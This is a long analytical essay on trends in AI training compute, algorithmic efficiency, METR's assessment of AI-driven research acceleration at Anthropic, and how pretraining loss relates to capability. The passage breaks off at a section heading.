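Growth in AI compute before 2010 roughly followed Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double their number of transistors every two years. It sped up around 2010 as the field took up deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, a few companies began to spend far more on their models than anyone else, and the researchers who measured the trend treated those models as a separate group. At first these models used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the others, but their compute seemed to grow more slowly.

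This grouping explains OpenAI's result fairly well. Its trend line started among ordinary models in 2012 and ended among very expensive ones in 2017, so the slope included the jump between the groups as well as the growth within them.

But the grouping is the weakest part of the analysis. The researchers picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Moving the threshold changes the large-scale doubling time only from about 10 to 12 months, but the 95% confidence interval for the 16 models is wide, running from 7.7 to 17.1 months. The slowdown might have been noise, or it might have come from the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, limited budgets, the difficulty of running thousands of chips together, or large models that companies kept secret.

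The large-scale trend would also have predicted GPT-4's training compute poorly, because it grew too slowly, whereas OpenAI's grew too fast. Its line stood at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022, and at 2.3× a year it would have reached only 2 × 10²⁴ by March 2023, a tenth of the true figure. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the line describes typical large-scale models and GPT-4 was the largest of all. Still, a forecaster in 2022 who relied on the newest and most relevant-looking number in the paper would have forecast far too little compute.

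### The ten largest models at any time

In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024), Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models from 2010 to May 2024, more than three times as many as Sevilla and colleagues had for that period. Sevilla was an author of both. This time, Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one among the ten largest at its release.

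On the same data, the earlier rule for large-scale models gives growth of 3.7× a year and the top-ten rule gives 5.3×, which compounds to a 36-fold difference over a decade. The choice of ten hardly matters, since any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.15× and 5.44×.

| Models in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models, 2010 to 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
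| Ten largest, 2010 to 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models, 2017 to 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models, from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The researchers found no convincing break in the trend for all notable models, but they did find one around 2018 for the ten largest. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero excluded, a kinked line had a better BIC than a straight one (202 against 222) and did better in all thousand bootstrap samples. This is strong evidence that growth slowed, but the evidence on how much is weaker, because including the two AlphaGo systems lowers the recent rate from 4.2× to 3.3×.

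Language models grew by 9.5× a year because they started well below the largest AI systems of 2017 and caught up around 2020, about when GPT-3 came out. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate would have predicted 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4, eight times too much. Using only OpenAI's numbered GPT models gives 10.9× a year, but that estimate is based on five models and has an interval from 4 to 63.

Short periods are nearly as bad, because two years of data cannot show whether a trend has held. For notable models released after February 2022, the researchers estimated growth of 4.4× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×.

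As a test, Epoch AI projected training compute forward from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release. Growth of 4× a year gives about 10²⁵ FLOP and 5× gives 3 × 10²⁵, which bracket the estimated 2 × 10²⁵. But GPT-4 was in the data used to calculate those rates, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Those rates put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a forecast made at the time could have given the right order of magnitude, but with a ninefold range.

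Comparing AlexNet with GPT-4 gives a rougher check over a full decade. Training compute rose from 5 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ten and a half years, an increase of 7.6 orders of magnitude, or 5.3× a year. This matches the growth rate for the ten largest models from 2010 to 2024, but the match is partly luck because individual models scatter widely around the trend.

### The present figure of 5× a year

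Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The estimate is based on the five largest models at any given time, and the trend among them has risen by a factor of about 10,000. The 5× rate is higher than the 4.3× from the five-model example above, partly because that example starts with GPT-3, which was far larger than most other language models in 2020, and a high starting point lowers the measured growth rate.

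Writers often quote other Epoch AI figures without the dates or the sample. *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4× a year for notable models since 2010, and *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives 4.8× for frontier models since 2020. These estimates cover different groups of models or come from different dates, so a difference between them does not mean that growth has sped up or slowed down. The choice matters to a forecast, since 5× a year produces about twice as much growth over six years as 4.4× does. It is safest to take the number from Epoch AI's own page and record its sample and date.

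### Clusters have grown more slowly than training runs

Pilz and colleagues also fitted trends for the machines, using 57 clusters from the dataset they assembled. Each was among the world's ten fastest when it started running, between 2019 and early 2025.

| Property of the leading clusters | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed at 16-bit precision | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× |
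| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Power | 2.0× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× |

The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6× a year, which multiplies to 2.6×, close to the measured 2.5× growth in total computing speed. Cost grew 1.9× a year, so computing speed per dollar grew 2.5 ÷ 1.9 = 1.3× a year. Speed per chip rose faster in these clusters than for AI chips in general, which improved about 1.4× a year at 16 bits, because the leading clusters tend to get the best chips.

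Comparing only the record-holders would have given a different answer. The fastest cluster at the start of 2019 was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100 chips and a speed of 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Colossus was 57 times as fast six years later, which is growth of only 1.9× a year. Summit was well ahead of most other clusters of its day, much as GPT-3 was among language models. (A footnote in the paper prints Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁹. At that speed Colossus would have been only six times as fast, though the main text correctly says more than 50.)

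Company clusters grew 2.7× a year, faster than the whole group, while government and university clusters grew 1.9×. The company rate rises to 3.0× if each cluster is measured at the fastest precision its chips support, because newer chips can work with fewer bits.

Training compute grew 4× to 5× a year over the same period, compared with 3.0× for the clusters. Most of the difference is due to longer runs, whose length grew about 1.4× a year. The computing speed that the largest runs needed grew 3.4× a year, a little faster than the clusters, but that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

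If the gap is real, developers could have closed it by using more of the roughly tenfold margin that the largest company clusters had over the largest runs. Part of that margin may be an artifact of the calculation, which uses an H100 cluster's 8-bit speed even if the developer trained at 16 bits. Developers can also spread a run over several clusters. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

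If training compute grows 5× a year, clusters grow 3× and runs lengthen by 1.4×, the share of the cluster in use has to grow by 5 ÷ (3 × 1.4) = 1.19× a year. If that share had room to grow tenfold, it would reach its limit in 13 years. If runs stopped getting longer, the share would have to grow by 1.67× a year and would reach the limit in four and a half years.

Gaps in the dataset could affect these findings. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and about half of the clusters behind the 25 largest training runs. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. One secret cluster from 2023, for example, could change which machines belonged in the top ten.

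### More chips, longer runs, better chips

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into growth in the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the training run. It fitted a line to each of these for the ten largest models at any time. Because the three multiply to give total compute, each one's share of the growth has to be calculated from logarithms.

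| Source | Growth per year | OOM per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 0.23 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 0.18 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 0.15 | 27% |
| All three | 3.6× | 0.56 | |

For example, the share for more chips is log 1.69 ÷ log 3.6 = 41%. The product is lower than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period because each line is based on a different set of models. Developers often disclose only one of the three quantities. When the researchers used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year.

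Higher utilisation may also have contributed. Utilisation rose by about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with data, which would account for 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small.

The split depends somewhat on the sample. Among the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the increase in the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth. Starting the sample in 2017 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6× a year. When Epoch AI looked at run length alone, for 38 large language models since 2020, it found growth of 1.4× a year instead of 1.53×. The order of importance is probably right, but the percentages are accurate to within about ten points at best.

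The split matters because some sources of growth may not last. Developers can keep buying chips for as long as they have the money and electricity, but they cannot keep lengthening their training runs forever. If run length had stayed constant since 2020 and nothing else had changed, training compute would have grown 5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6× a year.

### Does the fivefold trend still hold?

Epoch AI updated its dashboard in November 2026, but its growth figure of 5× a year is best read as a measurement of 2020 to 2025. At that rate, the reported 10,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years, so a trend starting at the beginning of 2020 ends in about September 2025. Nobody outside the companies can say for certain whether growth has continued at the same rate, because the leading developers rarely disclose their compute totals. The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, from July 2025.

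Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), written two months before Grok 4 came out, guessed that growth would slow to around 3.5× a year. Spending on training runs was growing about 2.6× a year and computing power per dollar about 1.35×, which multiply to 3.5×. The essay argued that runs would stop getting longer, because a developer whose methods are improving quickly loses more by committing to a long run. It also noted that, apart from xAI, companies had kept few models in service that were trained with much more compute than GPT-4.

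GPT-6 Astra is the best available test of the trend. If compute had grown 5× a year from Grok 4, a run at Astra's release in September 2026 would have used 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hardware formula gave 0.8 to 1.8 × 10²⁷ for Astra, which is lower by a factor of 1.8 to 4. Adding Astra to the five-model example lowers the growth rate from 4.3× a year to between 3.8× and 4.1×. This is some evidence that growth has slowed, but it depends on a training time that Infobae reported without a source. Astra also may not be the largest run of 2026, since Google, Anthropic or xAI could have done a larger one without disclosing it.

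Missing models usually make growth look slower than it is, because when a record-setting run is kept secret, the largest known run is an older, smaller one. Existing estimates could err in the other direction. Outsiders who cannot see a run tend to assume it used about as much compute as the trend predicts, so their estimate appears to confirm the trend. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which showed that such guesses can be several times too high. The disclosure does not show that the trend has ended, because the trend concerns only the largest runs.

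Company spending gives an independent check on how much compute developers could afford. In a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You found that compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the performance a dollar buys in new AI chips has grown about 1.5× a year since 2023. Multiplying spending growth by this rate gives growth in computing power of about 6× a year at Anthropic and 4.5× at OpenAI. The true rates are probably lower because both companies still use older chips.

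So there seems to be enough money for fivefold growth, but that doesn't show that it went into larger training runs, because the same budgets also pay for inference and experiments. Training compute totals for newer models also have to include reinforcement learning (RL), which was a small part of training for most of the language models behind the trend up to 2024. Redwood Research guessed that the RL for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining. Totals that left out RL would omit much of the growth since 2024.

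For a forecast, 5× a year is a fair description of growth from 2020 to 2025, and 3.5× is a sensible lower case for the time since. Projections at the two rates diverge by a factor of only 1.4 a year, and an outside estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of three either way, so it would take about three years for the gap to grow as large as the error. A published total would be more informative than several years of outside estimates. If OpenAI reported about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra, the run would be on the line of fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, and a report of 10²⁷ FLOP would put it at a third of that level.

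## Separating better algorithms from more compute

Training compute grew about 5× a year from 2020 to 2025, and over the same years developers learned to get more out of each operation. They found better network designs, training methods and data. To put both kinds of growth on one scale, forecasters use effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is how many times more compute an earlier, fixed set of methods would have needed for the same result. If a company trains a model with four times the compute of its last one, using methods three times as efficient, effective compute grows by

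4 × 3 = 12 times, or 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude

The new model should perform about as well as a model trained with the old methods and 12 times the compute. Usually nobody has trained that larger model, so researchers have to estimate the multiplier from indirect evidence. Published estimates range from about 2× to 60× a year.

The split between physical compute and algorithmic efficiency matters even when the total is the same. If physical compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year. In 2025, Redwood Research guessed 3.5× and 4.5×, which gives about 16×. But if the largest training runs stopped growing, the first forecast would fall to 3× a year and the second to 4.5×. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 240× under the first and 1,800× under the second. Both figures assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate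 without more compute, which is doubtful.

### Less compute for the same score

The most direct way to measure the multiplier is to find how little compute a newer method needs to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image recogniser. They rebuilt 15 later models and found that by 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute. The requirement had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year.

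Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that how much of an improvement is credited to algorithms depends on the score used as the target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the new ones look only slightly better. With a hard target, nearly all of the improvement seems to come from algorithms, because the old methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

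### Refitting the scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single score by fitting one equation to many models at once. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially over time, so that each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. Because compute is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates together give the growth in effective compute from better methods.

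"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses data on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on three standard collections of text. After comparing about 90 versions of the equation fitted to these data, the paper finds that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×.

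Ho and colleagues' best-known figure is a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. It comes from averaging their ten best versions of the equation, which gave a halving time of 7.8 months. Using 8.4 months instead cuts the gain roughly in half. They also caution that no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, accounting for a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. When the researchers instead calculated how much each factor had reduced the models' errors, they attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute.

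A serious weakness of the equation is that it treats every developer as having equally good methods in any given year, when those with the most compute may also have had the best methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the study's authors, concedes that this assumption is false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that true growth could be as much as nine times slower. With newer data, the study's 95% interval widened to 1.5–64× a year.

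### Removing innovations one at a time

If methods really became thousands of times more efficient, researchers should be able to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to do so with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They replaced modern components of a small language model with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

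Most components gave a gain of less than 2×. Their benefits also overlapped, so all the changes together gave only 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× obtained by multiplying the separate gains. The researchers then included estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested: 3× for better data, 2× for mixtures of experts and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total was still only 76×.

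Two changes mattered much more in large models. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At 2017 compute levels, the gap was about 77 times. The second change was a better balance between model size and data. Developers who followed an influential 2020 formula made their models too large for the amount of text, and the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022 corrected this.

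For typical notable models of 2023, which used about 10²² FLOP, the extrapolated gains are 352× from the transformer, 3.7× from the rebalancing and 2.6× from everything else. Their product is about 3,400×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

Gundlach and colleagues say their total is smaller than the 22,000× estimate by a factor of 6.5, but that estimate starts in 2014 and theirs in 2012. At the 2.83× yearly rate they quote for the earlier study, eleven years would give about 93,000×, so the gap over the same period is closer to a factor of 28.

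Their own extrapolation is also long. The largest models they trained had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's essay notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude less compute than the models the experiments were meant to explain. More careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better, which would shrink the gap.

### Gains that grow with scale

A single multiplier describes an improvement only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Suppose that with an old method the removable part of the error falls in proportion to C^−0.05 as compute C rises, and with a new method in proportion to C^−0.06. Set C to 1 for a small run in which the two perform equally well. The old method then needs C^(0.06 ÷ 0.05) = C^1.2 to match the new one, so the efficiency multiplier is C^0.2:

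| Size of run | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 |

If compute grows 5× a year, this multiplier grows 5^0.2 = 1.4× a year even if no one invents a new algorithm. Multiplying the growth rates for compute and efficiency still works as long as compute keeps growing at the same pace. If compute growth slows, efficiency gains slow too, and a forecast that holds the efficiency rate fixed will be too high.

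The growth rate also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixtures of experts. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but 0% relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Both rates are correct, but only the zero rate describes progress beyond the transformer.

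*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough training compute to use them. If AI systems suddenly designed much better algorithms in that case, developers would not get most of the benefit until they did larger training runs.

But dependence on scale cannot be the whole explanation. Epoch AI points out in its essay that capabilities had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Anthropic also set records with models trained using less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is further evidence that developers can make progress without ever-larger training runs.

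### How much is better data?

Better training data also reduces the compute needed for a given result, and most estimates count this as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of the gain, although he sees signs that new architectures and training methods have begun to contribute more.

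Epoch AI's essay calls this plausible because models have changed less than the estimates suggest. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had grown 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have needed about a million times less compute than GPT-2's to reach the same result, yet the two designs are recognisably similar. Much of the change was in the training text, which developers now filter heavily and supplement with synthetic data.

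Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They compared GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, which has newer components throughout. They also compared the sort of text used for GPT-2, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, with a much larger 2025 collection chosen by software trained to recognise useful text. Data made the larger difference, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models was unimportant.

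How developers get better data matters for a forecast. A better filter is code that can improve every later training run, much like a new algorithm. Redwood Research argues that data which people have to write or companies have to buy instead accumulates with spending, as chips do, and does not multiply the value of all the compute a company has.

### Catching up 60 times a year

The highest estimate is for how fast other developers can match an existing model. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten tests. For each of several scores on the index, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time.

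The lines for different scores gave rates from 2.1× to 30,000× a year. Scher's weighted average was 57× and the median was 16×. As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The newer one came 7.5 months later and did better with about a tenth of the compute, which is a rate of about 40× a year.

One critic objected that the result was driven by Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which are widely seen as having made up for weaker methods with a lot of compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim.

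But the average depends heavily on the 30,000× rate, which is for models scoring at least 45. Leaving out that score reduces the average from 57× to about 25×. Grok 3 was the first model in the sample to reach it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later, with roughly a fifteenth of the compute according to the outside estimates given earlier. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Even without Grok 3, the rate for that score stays above 3,000× a year, which suggests that seven months of data are too few to show a trend. The median is therefore a better summary than the average.

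Newer models may also look more efficient than they are, because developers have had more time to train for the benchmarks. Many reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference compute that Scher's method does not count. Scher's overall judgement was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic still expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold in the following year, so he and Scher agreed that catching up is much faster than 3× a year.

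Progress at the frontier differs from catching up to it. A developer that is catching up knows the result is possible and can train on the leading model's output, while a developer at the frontier has no better model to distil. A forecast of the best models that used the 60× rate would have effective compute growing 5 × 60 = 300× a year, compared with 5 × 3 = 15× for an efficiency gain of 3×. After three years, the first forecast would be 8,000 times higher than the second.

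| Source | Method | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute needed to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law fitted across years | 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Ablations and extrapolation | 2012–2023 | 2.1×, compared with LSTMs |
| Redwood Research | Judgement, including RL | 2023–2025 | 4.5× |
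| Scher | Least compute for each score | 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (average) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, all stages of training | Recent years | 10× (2× to 50×) |

Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months. One is Ho and colleagues' result for pretraining. Another is a guess of 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third is based on the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. A method that makes a model cheaper to run does not necessarily make it cheaper to train, so the third estimate is weak support for the first.

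For frontier models, 3× a year is a reasonable low case for pretraining alone. Including the later stages of training probably raises the rate, but the evidence is too limited to choose confidently between 4× and 10×.

### Finding algorithms takes compute too

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that much recent progress comes from algorithms. Redwood Research similarly judged in 2025 that a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods would not be much worse than OpenAI's o3, then one of the best models available. Both statements are about what makes a finished model good, not how much compute researchers used to discover the methods.

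A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared if compute had not become cheaper. The commenter says papers tend to credit insight for inventions that really came from trial and error that researchers could not have afforded earlier.

Some ideas also have to be tested at a large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's essay. Small tests can also understate an idea's value. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in the smallest experiments, so a company that tested only tiny models could have missed most of the benefit.

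OpenAI's spending fits this view, since final training runs took only about a tenth of its research compute budget in 2024. A cap on the size of final runs would leave most of such a budget untouched, so algorithms could keep improving for some time. A shortage of chips would slow both training runs and research.

McCandlish's statement is therefore compatible with the view that research needs compute. Nobody has observed how fast algorithms improve at a leading company whose compute has stopped growing, because these companies have kept adding chips.

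The question becomes more important if AI systems do the research. Economists describe the returns to research with a number r, defined so that doubling all the research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve their own methods could in principle keep speeding up progress even with a fixed amount of hardware, while if r is below 1, progress slows down. Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

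According to Epoch AI's essay, some of those estimates are biased downward because they assume that efficiency grew only 3× a year. But they are also biased upward, because they attribute to researchers gains that came from using existing methods in larger training runs. On balance, the author thinks limited compute would probably prevent an extreme acceleration, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%.

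### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

The best outside evidence so far on AI's contribution to research is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Over 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its key staff.

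An assessment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising. The assessment relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7× left out the newest internal models.

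METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Compute could still have been growing and contributing to progress, as long as its growth had not sped up.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, then by that estimate it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

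Doubling the pace of progress on the index may require algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that before October 2025 Anthropic's compute grew 5× a year and its efficiency 3×. Effective compute then grew 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, and twice that is 2.35. If compute still grows 5× a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, efficiency has to supply the other 1.65, or 45× a year. Such a large figure is a reason to doubt the assumptions. The index consists of tasks with checkable answers, which developers can train for directly, so METR warned that it might overstate the acceleration.

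Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and noted that speeding up individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to test it on. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

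The doubling could be an overestimate if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, because an ordinary pace would then look fast. It could be an underestimate if some growth rates have risen again recently. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a post in which McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated the acceleration.

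METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely without a big increase in some other input, because research tends to have diminishing returns and progress had depended on growing compute. After seeing the internal data, it found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how much a shortage of compute would slow the research.

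## What "several times more capable" can mean

A model trained with ten times the effective compute of an earlier one should be better, but there is no general sense in which it is ten times better. Saying that one quantity is ten times another requires a unit and a zero point, which compute has and capability lacks. Forecasters therefore measure a proxy for capability, and how many times more capable the newer model appears depends heavily on which proxy they choose.

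The table compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from March 2023 and o1 from December 2024, which reasons at length before it answers. Lower pretraining loss is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The losses come from OpenAI and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the ECI scores from Epoch AI, and the time horizons from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

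| Yardstick | GPT-4 | o1 | Change | Does "twice as much" have a meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.91 | 0.904 | 0.7% lower | No, because the lowest possible loss is unknown |
| ECI | 126.2 | 142.7 | 16.5 points higher | No, because the zero is arbitrary |
| Time horizon | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 10 times longer | Yes, for the length of tasks |
| Cost of a fixed result | – | – | Depends on the task | Yes, for money |

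Depending on the measure, o1 was 0.7% better than GPT-4, 13% better, or ten times better. Only time and cost have a true zero, and neither measures capability itself.

### What ten times the compute does to the loss

The best-tested effect of compute is on pretraining loss. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that if developers choose the best model size for their compute C, the loss follows a power law:

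loss ∝ C^−0.05

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^(1 ÷ 0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

This law has to fail eventually, because it has the loss falling towards zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Several different words can often come next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the source of the Chinchilla scaling law, allowed for this with the fixed term E in the equation that Ho and colleagues later adapted:

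loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D), which takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The equation gives a loss of

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times the compute pays for about √10 = 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens:

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

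The total falls by only 4%, but the part that training can remove falls by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175. If the developer divides the extra compute in the best way, the removable part is proportional to C^−0.154, where 0.154 is αβ ÷ (α + β), so ten times the compute cuts it by 30%.

| Increase in compute | Cut in total loss (Kaplan, 2020) | Cut in removable loss (Hoffmann, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 11% | 30% |
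| 100× | 21% | 51% |
| 1,000× | 29% | 65% |

The two columns measure different things, so the 30% figure doesn't mean that Hoffmann and colleagues were more optimistic. For a model of Chinchilla's size, their equation predicts a 4% cut in total loss, while the earlier law predicts 11%.

Both laws predict a model's loss, but not whether a model with that loss can write a working program or prove a theorem.

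### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its own models. Companies had generally kept such figures secret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's loss on the same text, which came from its own codebase and was kept out of training.

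The table also lists perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2.7 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 | None given |
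| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

From the first row to the last, the loss fell by 23%. Over the same range, OpenAI's models went from holding a conversation to answering questions that mathematicians had long worked on. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI could match abilities to losses only after training the models.

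The match also doesn't prove that the lower loss produced the mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that everything about these models has been improving, so any two measures of progress will tend to move together. OpenAI's reinforcement learning (RL) presumably improved during those years too.

### Why a ratio of losses is hard to interpret

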